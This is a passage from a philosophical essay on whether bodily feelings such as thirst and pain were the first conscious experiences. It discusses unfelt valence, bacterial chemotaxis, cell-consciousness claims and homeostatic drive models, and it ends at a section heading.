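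Newen and Montemayor's account explains burns and suffocation better than thirst, which usually builds up slowly over hours. Their experimental evidence is also weaker than it first appears. They cite a study in which electrical stimulation of the thalamus woke anaesthetised macaques, which then responded to pain but couldn't do tasks requiring attention. The monkeys also responded to sights or other perceptual stimuli, so their state was not purely affective. According to the original study's title, the thalamus modulates consciousness through its control of the cortex, so the study is poor evidence for consciousness without a cortex.

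| Account | First experience | Animals that have it | Why bodily feeling alone wasn't first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman | A scene linked to memory | Mammals and birds | Needs work unconsciously until perception joins them |
| Feinberg and Mallatt | Perhaps a visual image; later, images and affects | Vertebrates, arthropods, cephalopods | Detailed maps are enough for experience |
| Godfrey-Smith | A point of view, good and bad feelings, or both | Vertebrates, arthropods and some others | The two sides may have separate histories |
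| Vallortigara | A touch that feels good or bad | Possibly very simple animals | Feeling begins with movement and outside stimulation |
| Klein and Barron | A world perceived from one place, with things to approach or avoid | Vertebrates and some invertebrates, including insects | A need can't guide action without a view of the options |
| Ginsburg and Jablonka | Inner and outer sensations together | Vertebrates, some arthropods, cephalopods | Objects and values are useful only together |
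| LeDoux | Perhaps gut feelings without specific content | Full feelings in humans; other mammals uncertain | Survival circuits work without feeling |
| Newen and Montemayor | Pain and other bodily alarms | At least vertebrates | They think it was first |

### Dating one experience before another

*Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence* notes that the earliest fossils of vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods come from Cambrian rocks between about 540 and 500 million years old. Judging from their living relatives, these animals moved around actively and navigated, so the paper concludes that they had mental images. But fossils are much better evidence about senses than about needs. An eye can leave a clear impression in rock, whereas the few cells that detect concentrated blood almost never would. Sight would therefore look older than thirst in the fossil record even if thirst came first,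 and neither organ shows that the animal felt anything.

Biologists can also work out which of two traits came first from animals that have only one of them, such as feathered dinosaurs that couldn't fly. The equivalent here would be an animal with conscious sight but no good or bad feelings, or the reverse. Feinberg and Mallatt's tests identify the same three groups for images and for affects, so they reveal no such animal.

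Even an animal that seems to have feelings without perception, or perception without feelings, might not show which came first. The philosopher Walter Veit, who thinks that good and bad feelings came first, has said that an animal with rich senses and hardly any evaluation would count against his view. De Weerd and Dung (2025), in *How to Live in the Moment*, point out that such an animal's senses might be entirely unconscious, in which case it would not be evidence either way. Similarly, a blind worm that avoids harm could have feelings without perception, or no experience at all. Living animals may also differ from their ancestors. Godfrey-Smith's spiders, for example, might descend from animals with richer motivation, as ostriches descend from birds that flew.

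De Weerd and Dung warn against circular reasoning. If the theory is that experience requires a certain kind of brain, and such brains first appeared in the Cambrian, then the Cambrian date follows from the theory and can't be used to support it.

De Weerd and Dung think the main evidence has to come from living animals, including humans. Researchers could look for what changes in the human brain when unfelt thirst becomes felt, and what changes when an unseen stimulus becomes seen. If lampreys, for example, had the first mechanism but not the second, that would be some evidence that thirst was felt before anything was seen. This inference assumes that the first mechanism does the same job in lampreys as in humans, and that the lampreys' ancestors had not lost the second.

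Experience may also have no single starting date. *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons* quotes Godfrey-Smith's view that consciousness probably varies by degree, perhaps along many dimensions. If thirst and sight both became conscious gradually over the same period, which came first would depend on how developed we decided each had to be to count as conscious.

### Stories that explain only cognition

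Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, challenges nearly all of these theories by pointing out that people have told similar origin stories for cognition alone. Moving animals need to separate their own motion from outside events, and foraging bees need to compare options, but it doesn't follow that they need to feel anything to do so. A theory of what consciousness evolved for has to explain what consciousness adds to this processing, and LeDoux's comparison of conscious and unconscious perception is one attempt to find out.

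Veit's affect-first theory holds that Cambrian animals had so many competing things to do that they needed a common scale of value to choose between them, and that feeling good or bad provided it. De Weerd and Dung reply that even if animals needed such a scale, this shows only what valence is for, and Veit would still have to show that the scale works better when the animal feels it. Veit accepts that an unfelt scale could do the job, but thinks a felt one is easier to evolve and more efficient. De Weerd and Dung find no evidence for this. Mikhalevich adds that if valence and consciousness are separate traits, natural selection may have favoured valence alone, with feeling as a by-product.

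## Whether good and bad can register without being felt

When a rat works to switch off a current in its brain, affect-first theorists conclude that the current feels bad to the rat. This inference is safe only if nothing can register as bad in an animal without being felt. If good and bad can register unfelt, animals may have sought water and avoided injury for hundreds of millions of years before any of them felt thirst or pain, and their behaviour would be weak evidence of when feeling began.

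### Zombies without feelings

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that works exactly as a person does but experiences nothing. Chalmers argued that explaining what a cognitive function does never automatically explains why experience comes with it. Solms and colleagues reply that he could say this only because he had cognitive functions in mind. Since they think a feeling has to be felt, they conclude that an **affective zombie**, a creature with all the workings of feeling but no experience, is impossible.

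Nagel's agreement is notable because he famously argued, using the example of a bat, that physical theories leave out what experience is like. In a 2023 lecture he called Solms's case persuasive and said that affect is sufficient for consciousness. He also said that a theory uniting mind and body should look first to bodily pleasure and pain, hunger and thirst. In the passages that Solms and colleagues quote, Nagel endorses the conclusion but doesn't add an argument for it.

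A feeling has to be felt, but only because of what we mean by "feeling". Solms and colleagues allow that some affective functions need not involve consciousness, and Solms grants that an unconscious mechanism might have done what feeling does. That is consistent with ruling out affective zombies, because a creature with a different mechanism wouldn't have all the workings of feeling. But then we can't tell from behaviour alone which mechanism an animal has.

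Solms and colleagues describe one zombie that would behave differently from a feeling animal. Zebrafish return to places where they have received drugs such as cocaine, although the drugs meet no nutritional need. A zombie without felt uncertainty, they say, would detect the lack of nutrition and stop returning. But this zombie also has better information than the fish, because it can read its own nutritional state directly. If it had the same unreliable signals as the fish and acted on an unfelt estimate of its uncertainty, it would keep returning too.

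### Swapping pleasure and pain

Solms and colleagues also rely on the argument that swapping pleasure with pain would be disastrous, while swapping red with green need not be. But swapping two unfelt signals can be just as disastrous. If the signals that start and stop vasopressin release were swapped, the walker's kidneys would waste water just when the blood became too concentrated. So the harm a swap would do is no evidence that anyone feels the things swapped.

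A defender could say that the swap should change only the feelings and leave the nerves as they were. We would then have to imagine someone who finds eating agonizing but goes back for more with apparent enthusiasm. Many people find this close to incoherent, since a feeling that attracts us in this way hardly seems to be agony. The argument's strength lies in this intuition, but Solms and colleagues concede that the swap argument applies only to affects that are already conscious, so someone who thinks that an early fish avoided damage without feeling anything can share the intuition.

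### A quality or an estimate

Whether valence can be unfelt depends partly on what it is. Mikhalevich describes two views distinguished by the philosopher Peter Carruthers. On the hedonic view, valence is a quality of experience itself, such as the awfulness of severe thirst, so it is always felt. On the representational view, which Carruthers defends, valence is the brain's estimate of how good or bad something is for the animal. This estimate comes in degrees and influences decisions, and it can be conscious but doesn't have to be.

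Jonathan Birch treats valence as a command instead, roughly "more of this!" or "less of this!", where "this" means the experience. Carruthers thinks such views also make valence necessarily conscious. He objects that a command alone wouldn't explain why valence is so useful in learning and decision-making. To explain that, he argues, valence has to carry information about what is good for the animal, which makes the command unnecessary. He also argues that in human brains, the urge to act and the valence of a state seem to be separate effects of a common cause. Mikhalevich is wary of the appeal to simplicity, because being simpler doesn't make an account of the mind more likely to be true.

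The hedonic view, on which valence is always felt, would give affect-first theorists the link they need between valence and feeling, but it could make feeling very widespread. Sea slugs have a small circuit that labels what they sense as rewarding or aversive. Feinberg and Mallatt suspect that it has too few neurons to produce feelings. If the hedonic view is right and these labels are valence, that suspicion must be wrong, and the same reasoning might extend feeling to bacteria, which approach some chemicals and avoid others. A supporter of the hedonic view could deny that the labels are valence. That seems sensible, but then approach and avoidance are not enough to show that an animal has valence.

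### Feeling as a by-product

Mikhalevich suggests that feeling is a by-product of selection for valence. This fits Carruthers's view well, but she thinks it could be true even if valence is always felt. She imagines that every feather is blue because of a quirk in how feathers develop. Every wing would then be blue, but a bird with feathers of another colour would fly just as well, so selection for flight would not have favoured the colour. To show that feeling is an adaptation, we would need to show that it contributes to what valence does, as the hollowness of feathers contributes to flight.

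The comparison suits the representational view better than the hedonic one. If valence is a felt quality, removing the feeling removes the valence, and the animal loses whatever valence did for it. On the representational view, an estimate could remain without the feeling. Mikhalevich also describes a middle possibility, in which feeling began as a by-product and selection later recruited it for making complex decisions.

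The best general argument against the by-product view goes back to William James, who pointed out in 1890 that harmful things mostly hurt and beneficial things mostly please. This match would be a strange coincidence if feelings had no effects, unless, as Solms's swap argument suggests, any conscious state that makes an animal avoid something has to feel bad. Burns would then hurt in any creature that felt them, even if selection favoured only the avoidance. So the swap argument, if it works, weakens one of the main reasons for thinking that feeling evolved because it was useful.

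If feeling is a by-product, bodily feeling could still have come first, but we couldn't date it by asking when it became useful.

### Feelings as reasons to act

Axel Cleeremans and Catherine Tallon-Baudry proposed in 2022 that experience matters because it has value for whoever has it, and that a creature without experience would have no reason of its own to do anything. Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues extend the proposal in *The value of consciousness* (2025). An animal can't observe its own fitness, which depends on facts such as the make-up of the next generation. On their account, feelings serve as a rough substitute. The unpleasantness of thirst signals that the animal's body is in a bad state and motivates the animal to change it.

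Feelings then make behaviour more flexible. Like Newen and Montemayor, Moncoucy and colleagues think that the pain of a burn teaches us to avoid the next one. Rats will put up with cold to reach tastier food. Eventually, animals can pursue feelings for their own sake, even when doing so no longer helps them survive. Moncoucy and colleagues think this is why people run ultramarathons and eat unhealthy food.

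Affect-first theorists' most interesting evidence is pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows damage between the cingulate cortex and the insula. Patients can say where an injury is but don't mind it, and they may do nothing to protect themselves. Detecting damage is evidently not enough to motivate someone. But these patients seem to have lost the felt unpleasantness and the motivation together, so the condition can't show whether one produced the other. Carruthers could say that both disappeared because the brain stopped estimating the injury as bad.

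Pursuing something after it has stopped being useful isn't a clear sign of feeling either. Some birds will try to sit on a giant dummy egg rather than their own, presumably because large size was once a reliable sign of an egg worth sitting on. An unfelt signal could mislead them just as well as a pleasant feeling could.

Moncoucy and colleagues accept that all these functions could in principle operate without experience, but think this would have required a different evolutionary history from ours. That is reasonable for humans, who undoubtedly feel things, but less helpful for an early fish, because we don't know whether its history had already produced feeling.

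### Unseen faces and a fruit drink

Psychologists have looked for positive and negative reactions that people do not feel. Berridge and Winkielman (2003), in *What is an unconscious emotion*, call the positive kind unconscious "liking", with quotation marks to distinguish it from felt pleasure. Winkielman and Berridge (2004), in *Unconscious emotion*, suggest that the systems behind basic affective reactions evolved before the systems for conscious awareness. They agree with affect-first theorists that affect is very old, but not that it was felt from the start.

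The main experiment is in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior* (Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger, 2005). Thirty-nine students rated their thirst and then judged the sex of faces on a screen. Before each visible face, which had a neutral expression, a hidden face appeared for 16 milliseconds. The hidden faces were all neutral in the first round. In the eight trials that followed, they were all happy, all neutral or all angry, depending on the student. The students then poured themselves a lemon-lime drink and drank as much as they liked. They also rated their mood, some before drinking and some afterwards.

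Statistical estimates for the thirstier students, those one standard deviation above the average, were as follows:

| Hidden faces | Poured (ml) | Drank (ml) | Mood (−5 to +5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 37 | 12 | 2.34 |
| Neutral | 58 | 29 | 2.02 |
| Happy | 79 | 46 | 1.70 |

Thirsty students drank almost four times as much after happy faces were flashed at them as after angry ones. Their mood was no better after the happy faces, and was in fact slightly worse, though not significantly. When the researchers later asked students which of two faces had just been flashed, they were right 51.6 per cent of the time, about what guessing would produce.

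In a second study, 29 students took one sip of the drink and rated it. Among those who rated the drink before their mood, thirsty students would pay an estimated 38 cents for a can after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. Thirsty students also wanted more of the drink after happy faces, but they didn't find it more delicious. Ratings of 20 mood words didn't reliably change.

The effects are large, but the evidence is limited. In the first study, an average of only 13 people saw each kind of face. Across the whole group, the faces made no significant difference to drinking. The effect appeared only when the analysis took thirst into account, and it tended to reverse among the least thirsty students. A further round, with the opposite expressions, had no significant effect.

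Winkielman and colleagues admit that they can't prove the absence of a feeling, but argue that a reaction strong enough to change what people drank should have been strong enough to notice. This is less convincing because the students drank only about 27 ml on average, less than two tablespoons, and a faint, passing feeling might be enough to change that. The mood scales also measured how people felt in general, not how they felt about the drink. In the second study, people did report wanting more of it, so their attraction is hard to describe as unfelt. The hidden faces may have started an unfelt process that ended in a conscious want.

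Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018) repeated the procedure with 50 students. Some saw the faces for 10 milliseconds and others for 200, which is long enough to see them. Students drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, 34 grams against 27 for the brief faces and 41 against 32 for the visible ones. Thirst again strengthened the effect on drinking, though not on pouring. Pleasant words did not increase drinking as happy faces did, which counts against the idea that the faces merely made students think of something good. In a second experiment, 48 students saw visible pictures or words. Pleasant pictures again increased drinking, but thirst made no difference.

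Neither kind of face changed mood significantly. Even visible smiles and frowns didn't change the ratings, which complicates the claim about unfelt affect. Such mild faces may alter behaviour without altering feeling, or the scale may be too coarse to detect their effect on it. We can't tell which unless some faces in the same experiment do change reported mood, showing that the scale works. Winkielman and Gogolushko call their conclusion about mood very tentative and say that it needs much larger samples.

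There are also doubts about whether the faces were hidden. *Unconscious Emotions Mindless Citations of Questionable Evidence* (2021), a critic's post on the blog Replication Index, discusses related experiments by other researchers. Its writer could not stop people detecting smiles on a computer screen, and failed to produce this kind of priming on measures of affect. Attempts to change how much people like something by pairing it with pleasant or unpleasant images have also mostly failed when people couldn't consciously perceive the pairing. These results concern whether people noticed the stimulus, not whether they felt their reaction to it. But if people did notice the smiles, a brief feeling becomes a more likely explanation of what they drank.

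Everyday life offers similar cases, such as Damasio's example of people who realise they have been anxious for a while. Mikhalevich rightly notes that failing to recognise a feeling isn't the same as failing to have one. But if defenders of felt valence explained every missing report this way, no experiment could count against their view. The explanation is most plausible when people can identify the feeling once someone draws their attention to it. Winkielman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which hidden faces changed how much people liked drawings, and participants denied any change of mood even after being alerted to the possibility. That is somewhat better evidence for an unfelt reaction, though the participants were recalling their mood at the end of the session.

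### Rats without a working forebrain

A rat licks rhythmically when it has sugar water in its mouth, but bitter quinine makes it gape and shake its head. In 1978, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren reported that rats whose forebrain had been surgically disconnected from the brainstem reacted to sweet and bitter tastes much like intact rats, although they wouldn't feed themselves. They also swallowed more of a liquid infused into the mouth when they were short of food than when they were full. So the brainstem can sort tastes into good and bad and take the body's needs into account.

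Anyone who thinks, like LeDoux, that feeling needs a cortex will see this as valence without feeling. But the cut was above the superior colliculus, so the rats kept the periaqueductal grey, the parabrachial nucleus and most of the other structures in which Merker, Panksepp and Solms place the basis of feeling. On their theories, the rats might still have enjoyed the sugar. The experiment is therefore evidence of unfelt valence only if we assume that the brainstem alone can't produce feeling.

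Unlike intact rats, the operated rats did not learn to reject a new taste that was followed by illness, an ability that Moncoucy and colleagues connect with feeling. They may have felt nothing, or they may have felt ill but been unable to connect the illness with the taste, since the operation also cut off forebrain regions involved in that kind of learning. A lower cut that left the taste nuclei in place but removed the influence of the periaqueductal grey would be a better test. If the reactions to sugar and quinine survived, even Solms would have a reason to call them unfelt.

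## Whether single cells feel or only fare well or badly

Grill and Norgren's rats told sugar from quinine without a working forebrain, but they still had a brainstem. A bacterium moves towards sugar and away from poisons with no neurons. Biologists understand how the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* does this better than they understand almost any other behaviour, so *E. coli* is a good case for asking whether things can go well or badly for a living thing that feels nothing.

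### How *E. coli* finds sugar

*E. coli* swims with five to ten flagella, thin filaments that rotate like propellers. When all the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments bundle together and push the cell forward in a run of about a second. When one or more motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles and ends up facing a random direction. The cell can't steer, but it reaches sugar by tumbling less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so its runs towards the sugar last longer.

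Receptors in the cell membrane control the tumbling. Bechtel and Bich (2021), in *Grounding cognition*, list five kinds, including one for the amino acid aspartate and one for the sugars ribose and galactose. Clusters of receptors hold an enzyme, CheA, which passes phosphate groups to a protein, CheY. When CheY carries a phosphate, it binds to the motors and makes them turn clockwise. Sugar at the receptors slows CheA down, so less CheY carries phosphate and the cell keeps running. Repellents speed CheA up.

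These reactions alone would register how much sugar there is, not whether the cell is finding more. A slower process makes the comparison. One enzyme steadily adds methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active. Another enzyme, which CheA activates, removes them. In a simplified model,

$$a = m - c, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = k\,(a_0 - a)$$

where $a$ is the activity of CheA, $m$ the amount of methylation and $c$ the strength of the sugar signal. The constant $a_0$ is the resting activity of CheA, and $k$ sets how fast methylation adjusts.

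Suppose $a_0$ is 1 and the cell has settled where $c$ is 2, so $m$ is 3. If the cell swims to where $c$ is 2.5, $a$ falls to 0.5 and the cell tumbles less. Methylation then climbs to 3.5, and $a$ returns to 1. If the cell now goes back to where $c$ is 2, $a$ rises to 1.5 and the cell tumbles more than it did when it was settled there. Methylation thus acts as a memory lasting a few seconds. Several definitions discussed earlier treat valence as a rate of change, and *E. coli* has a signal of that kind.

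The receptor Aer is the nearest thing *E. coli* has to interoception, because it responds to the cell's own energy supply. It reflects the state of the reactions by which the cell gets energy from oxygen, so the cell tends to stay where those reactions run well.

### In what sense sugar is good for a bacterium

**Biological normativity** is the sense in which things go well or badly for a living thing according to standards set by its own organisation, whether or not it feels anything. Galactose seems to be good for *E. coli* whatever anyone wants, whereas oil is good for an engine because people want the engine to run.

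Natural selection provides one standard for whether a cell fares well or badly. De Cesare (2022), in *Values in evolutionary biology*, describes Alexander Rosenberg and Daniel McShea's view that a polar bear's thick coat is good for insulation, and insulation is good for survival and reproduction. On this view, biology doesn't include the claim that survival and reproduction are good in themselves. Selection can also favour traits that are hard to call good for the cell itself. Some bacteria die soon after a virus infects them, before it can multiply, which protects neighbours that carry the same genes.

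The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem gave the organism a more active role, and De Cesare stresses his idea that it evaluates its environment. In 1943 Canguilhem argued that illness is a new norm for the individual who is ill, not a departure from the statistical average. He also wrote that even an amoeba lives by preferring some things and excluding others. A statistical average can't show what is good for a particular cell. Oxygen, for example, helps *E. coli* grow but poisons the bacterium that causes botulism.

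The philosopher Hans Jonas traced this standard to metabolism. A stone lasts because its material stays put, but a cell has to keep replacing its material or it stops existing. According to Evan Thompson's *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022), Jonas took this to mean that every cell has an interest in continuing to exist. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described the cell's organisation as **autopoiesis**, or self-production. Reactions inside the cell make its membrane, which holds together what the reactions need.

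Autopoiesis separates a living cell from a dead one, but it doesn't by itself make one living state better than another. Some artificial membranes produce more of themselves without metabolizing or responding to their surroundings, and they either persist or fall apart. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a theorist of cognition, therefore added **adaptivity**. An adaptive system can register whether it is getting closer to disintegrating and act to prevent it, so it can do badly while still alive.

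Some parts of chemotaxis, the bacterium's movement along chemical gradients, fit this account better than others. The receptor Aer fits best, because the cell's energy supply directly affects its survival. The other receptors respond to chemicals that are usually associated with survival. In the 1960s, the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* is also attracted to some chemicals that it can't use as food. A cell can therefore be wrong about what it needs, because what attracts it isn't always good for it.

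### From faring badly to feeling bad

Adaptive autopoiesis gives a bacterium a standard of better and worse that doesn't depend on an observer. Thompson, who helped develop this approach, asks whether it also gives the bacterium feelings. The argument for feeling is that an adaptive, self-producing cell responds to things as good or bad for itself, and that it must feel attracted or repelled to do so. On this argument, every living cell feels.

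Thompson thinks the second step is unsupported. The idea of responding to good and bad doesn't contain the idea of feeling, and biologists seem able to explain chemotaxis without it. He also points out that immune systems and insect colonies may have the same general kind of self-maintaining organisation, yet we don't usually think of them as sentient individuals. Bechtel and Bich find norms even in single enzymes. An enzyme that speeds up or slows down when another molecule binds to it applies a norm built into its structure, which the organism made. If norms were enough for feeling, we would have to ask whether enzymes feel.

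Some writers avoid the problem by using "sentience" in a weaker sense. Dodig-Crnkovic (2026), in *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, credits bacteria with minimal sentience because they move towards nutrients and away from toxins, but lists them as having no subjective experience. Varela similarly called an amoeba sentient in 1987 because it likes some things and not others, but denied that it is conscious of pain or pleasure. Nobody disputes that bacteria approach and avoid things, so calling this sentience doesn't help decide whether they feel.

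A more useful approach is to apply the word "valence" to bacteria and leave open whether they feel anything. In *The cognitive cell*, Lyon (2015) defines valence as an organism's capacity to value its surroundings relative to its own current state, and says that this valuation is implicit in the control of the flagella. In *Valuing what happens*, Lyon and Kuchling (2021) call for a biological account of valence, and their subtitle adds affect only "potentially". Separating valence from feeling fits Carruthers's view that valence is an estimate of good and bad that can be unfelt. Even on that view, *E. coli* might not have valence, since it isn't obvious that a methylated receptor estimates anything.

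### The claim that all cells feel

Arthur Reber and the plant cell biologist František Baluška think that feeling began with the first cells. *The CBC theory and its entailments* (Reber, Miller and colleagues, 2023) claims that all living organisms, and only living organisms, are self-aware and have experiences with valence. Reber and his colleagues say that bacteria learn, remember, find their way and cooperate, and they find it inconceivable that "dumb" mechanisms that evolved independently could do all this. In the version of the argument Thompson reports, behaviour without sentience could only be fixed and reflex-like, so the first cells would not have coped with a changing environment without it.

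Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cell consciousness*, reply that a few molecular reactions and a fairly simple set of equations explain how bacteria find their way. Cells in the same situation sometimes behave differently, but chance differences in their protein levels explain this. Most of a bacterium's other sensory pathways work independently and don't feed into a common decision.

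They also find no convincing evidence that bacteria learn associations. Some bacteria do prepare for a change before it comes, for example by responding to a rise in temperature as if oxygen were about to run low. But the individual cell has not learned to do this. Where the two changes often occurred together, natural selection favoured mutations that linked the responses.

These replies deal well with the argument from flexibility. *Debunking a myth* objects that defenders of cell consciousness treat every action as either robotic or conscious, and overlook how adaptable ordinary cell chemistry is. The methylation loop is a small example, because the same concentration of sugar has different effects depending on where the cell has just been. Even a sentient bacterium would still need separate mechanisms, such as a receptor for galactose and a motor to swim with.

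Robinson and colleagues go too far, however, when they say that the equations for chemotaxis leave no place for consciousness. Equations for every cell in a rat's brain wouldn't include feeling either, and that would be no reason to think that rats feel nothing. We can explain the bacterium's behaviour without mentioning feeling, but this doesn't show that the bacterium feels nothing.

### Reber and Damasio

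Damasio and Damasio reject the theory because a cell has no images of itself. Reber and colleagues reply that the dispute is about labels, since Damasio accepts the remarkable behaviour of bacteria and only refuses to call it consciousness. They contribute to this impression by using "sentience", "cognition" and "consciousness" as loose synonyms. If they meant only that bacteria sense and remember, Damasio could agree. But they also say that bacteria have experiences, which he denies, so the dispute is about more than labels.

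Reber and colleagues have a stronger point when they ask what neurons have that other cells lack. Damasio once co-wrote a paper that, as Thompson describes it, treated sentience as an inherent feature of electrically excitable cells. Thompson points out that bacteria, amoebae and plant cells are excitable too, so excitability can't be what distinguishes animals. Damasio now says the difference is representation, but *E. coli* has its chemical memory, and cyanobacteria have what Bechtel and Bich describe as an internal model of day and night, a chemical clock that regulates many of the cell's activities and keeps running in constant light.

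Even if only an image of the body counts, Damasio still has to explain why an organism feels its image of its body but not its image of the day.

Godfrey-Smith, whose approach doesn't depend on images, accepts that simple organisms evaluate their circumstances but holds that evaluation need not be felt. He therefore ties experience to the more complex lives of certain animals. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* similarly treats valenced states in animals as something to study without assuming that they are felt. If evaluation need not be felt, Reber has to find something in a bacterium that evaluation alone doesn't explain.

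### Continuity and the missing line

Reber and colleagues also argue from the continuity of life. If birds were the first animals to feel, for example, we would have to explain how feeling arose in them when their immediate ancestors had none. Reber and colleagues call this problem the "emergentist's dilemma" and avoid it by saying that life had feeling from the beginning. They add that other great innovations, including flight, had precursors in ancient microbes.

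However, a trait can evolve from a precursor that lacks it. No generation of dinosaurs was clearly the first to fly, but that doesn't mean their single-celled ancestors could fly. Feeling could likewise have developed gradually from valence that was not felt.

The argument is also hard to limit to cells, because life began gradually too. Between ordinary chemistry and bacteria there were probably membranes that reproduced, and later ones that regulated themselves a little. If feeling couldn't have emerged gradually in animals, it is hard to see how it could have emerged gradually in these membranes. We would be left with panpsychism, the view that all matter has some feeling, which Reber and Baluška don't hold.

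Reber and colleagues admit that they face a version of their own dilemma. In *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains*, Baluška, Miller and Reber (2021) look for a solution in the cell's structures, including its electrically excitable membrane, but it is no clearer how a membrane could produce feeling than how a brain could.

### Feeling cells in a feeling body

If every cell feels, a person is made up of trillions of sentient cells without noticing their sentience. According to Thompson, Reber and Baluška say that the cells keep their own sentience while contributing to the whole organism's, much as unconscious learning contributes to what we know. Thompson compares this to Leibniz's example of the roar of the sea, made up of the sounds of single waves that we would never notice on their own.

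Robinson and colleagues cite the objection that unconscious reflexes would be impossible if every nerve cell were conscious. That doesn't follow, because the cells in a reflex might feel something that the person doesn't. Thirst is a harder case for Reber, because it fades before the blood has recovered. If thirst pooled the feelings of the body's cells, it should last until they recovered. Reber could say that only certain neurons contribute to the person's feeling, but then it matters how those neurons connect with the rest of the brain, as his opponents have argued.

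### Cells under anaesthetic

Drugs that make people unconscious also stop some single-celled organisms, such as paramecia, from responding to their surroundings. These drugs also affect plants. Reber and colleagues ask why a species that feels no pain would respond to compounds that block pain.

The drugs could simply interfere with molecules that many kinds of cell share. Robinson and colleagues list several of the drugs' targets in humans, including ion channels and microtubules (fibres of the cell's internal skeleton), and say that plant cells have them too. A species can be sensitive to a drug without having evolved to respond to it, as humans are to snake venom. Reber and colleagues also cite the painkilling compounds that plants produce, but plants use morphine and nicotine as defences against animals, keeping them in sealed compartments or special cells until an attacker breaks the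 tissue.

*A litmus test for plant consciousness* notes that researchers have anaesthetised individual cells, and that sensitivity to anaesthetics is compatible with Reber's theory. But this is weak support, because a cell that stops responding may have lost only its ability to signal. A dentist's injection stops nerve fibres in the jaw from responding while the patient stays awake. During general anaesthesia, the patient's heart and kidney cells go on working. Reber could say that those cells are still sentient although the patient isn't, but then a person's loss of consciousness isn't evidence that an anaesthetised paramecium has lost any.

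### What feeling would add

A cell can use only some of its components at any time. The microbiologist Vic Norris argues in *Competitive Coherence Generates Qualia in Bacteria and Other Living Systems* (2021) that two demands compete to determine which ones it uses. The selected components must follow from the cell's previous state, and they must work together in present conditions. Norris suggests that this competition generates experiences, which may in turn help to determine the cell's next state.

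To illustrate the competition, he wrote a computer program with 100 elements, of which three were active at a time. It learned to give the right sequence of outputs for a sequence of inputs. He doesn't claim that the program had experiences. The selection process worked without them, which is a problem for his proposal. A real bacterium might still have experiences, but the simulation gives no reason to think that it needs them.

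Thompson warns against the opposite mistake of inferring that bacteria feel nothing because humans do similar things unconsciously. Our unconscious adjustments happen within a conscious creature, whereas a bacterium is a whole organism. This is fair, since the unfelt release of vasopressin in humans doesn't show that a bacterium regulating its own water feels nothing. Thompson adds that researchers may reasonably assume that cells feel if the assumption leads to new models and experiments. The anaesthetic work is the closest to such an experiment so far, and we can explain its results without the assumption.

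Thompson concludes that neither the case for sentience in all life nor the case for restricting it to animals is decisive. That doesn't make the two views equally likely. We have direct knowledge of feeling only in humans, and the similarities that make feeling plausible in a rat, such as a brainstem and cortex like ours, are missing in *E. coli*. On present evidence, things probably go well or badly for bacteria without their feeling anything.

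Even if Reber were right that single cells feel, the first feeling need not have been of the body. A sentient bacterium might have felt the sugar around it before its own hunger, because most of the chemoreceptors in *E. coli* respond to what is outside the cell, and only Aer responds mainly to the cell's energy supply.

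## Whether feeling begins when needs compete

*E. coli* has several needs, but Solms doesn't think it feels any of them. On his account, a need becomes felt when a brain puts it ahead of other needs and acts on it in a situation that no fixed routine covers. If so, animals that settle conflicts between needs should do something that bacteria, slime moulds and the unfelt parts of our own bodies can't.

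### Overheating and suffocation

Solms gives the example of an animal in a burning building whose overheating and suffocation both rate 8 out of 10. Solms and colleagues argue that its brain can't combine the two into one total, and they take this as a reason why different needs feel different.

They are right that plain addition fails. Suppose the animal can either cool off completely, which leaves suffocation at 8, or halve both problems. Either way the total is 8, so the sum gives it no reason to prefer one to the other. But addition isn't the only way to turn two needs into one number. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define an animal's **drive** as

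$$D = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\right)^{1/m}$$

where $h_i$ is the present value of a bodily variable such as temperature, $h_i^*$ is its ideal value, and $m$ and $n$ set the shape of the function. If $m$ and $n$ are both 2, the drive is the square root of the summed squares, which is the straight-line distance between the body's present state and its ideal one.

| State of the animal | Overheating | Suffocation | Plain sum | Drive |
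|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 8 | 16 | 11.3 |
| After cooling off completely | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| After halving both | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.7 |

In this theory, the reward for an action is the amount by which it lowers the drive. Halving both needs gives a reward of 5.7 and cooling off gives 3.3, so relieving both needs together is rewarded more on this single scale.

The same formula makes needs compete. Cutting hunger from 8 to 4 earns a reward of 4 if the animal isn't thirsty, but only 2.4 if its thirst is 8. Keramati and Gutkin connect this with evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. They make $n$ larger than $m$, and both larger than 1, so that food is also more rewarding to a hungrier animal. Balanced relief still earns the larger reward with those settings.

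Solms replies that a single number can hide a hard limit on survival. Suppose that suffocation is fatal at 9, and an animal must choose between a cool room with worse air, where its need to cool down is 0 and its need for air is 9, and a corridor where both needs are 7. The drive is 9 in the cool room and 9.9 in the corridor, so an animal that minimizes drive would choose the cool room and die. Solms and colleagues therefore want the model behind the number to ensure that each need is met.

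This is a good criticism of the formula, but it gives little support to the claim about feeling. A brain could rule out every plan that is likely to push a variable past its limit, then compare the drives of the rest. Lifts follow a similar rule, since an overloaded lift won't move however urgent the trip is. The drive formula also takes in each variable separately before combining them. So it is easy to keep needs apart, and doing so doesn't seem to require that they feel different.

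Keramati and Gutkin point out that the drive can be read as surprise, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability of finding the animal in its current state. Solms measures shortfalls in much the same way. The two theories therefore agree more about how needs combine than Solms's objection to totals suggests. It is uncertain whether brains calculate a drive at all. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023), which uses Keramati and Gutkin's theory to model salt craving, says it is unclear how anyone could observe the drive function in the brain.

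### Hungry and thirsty mice

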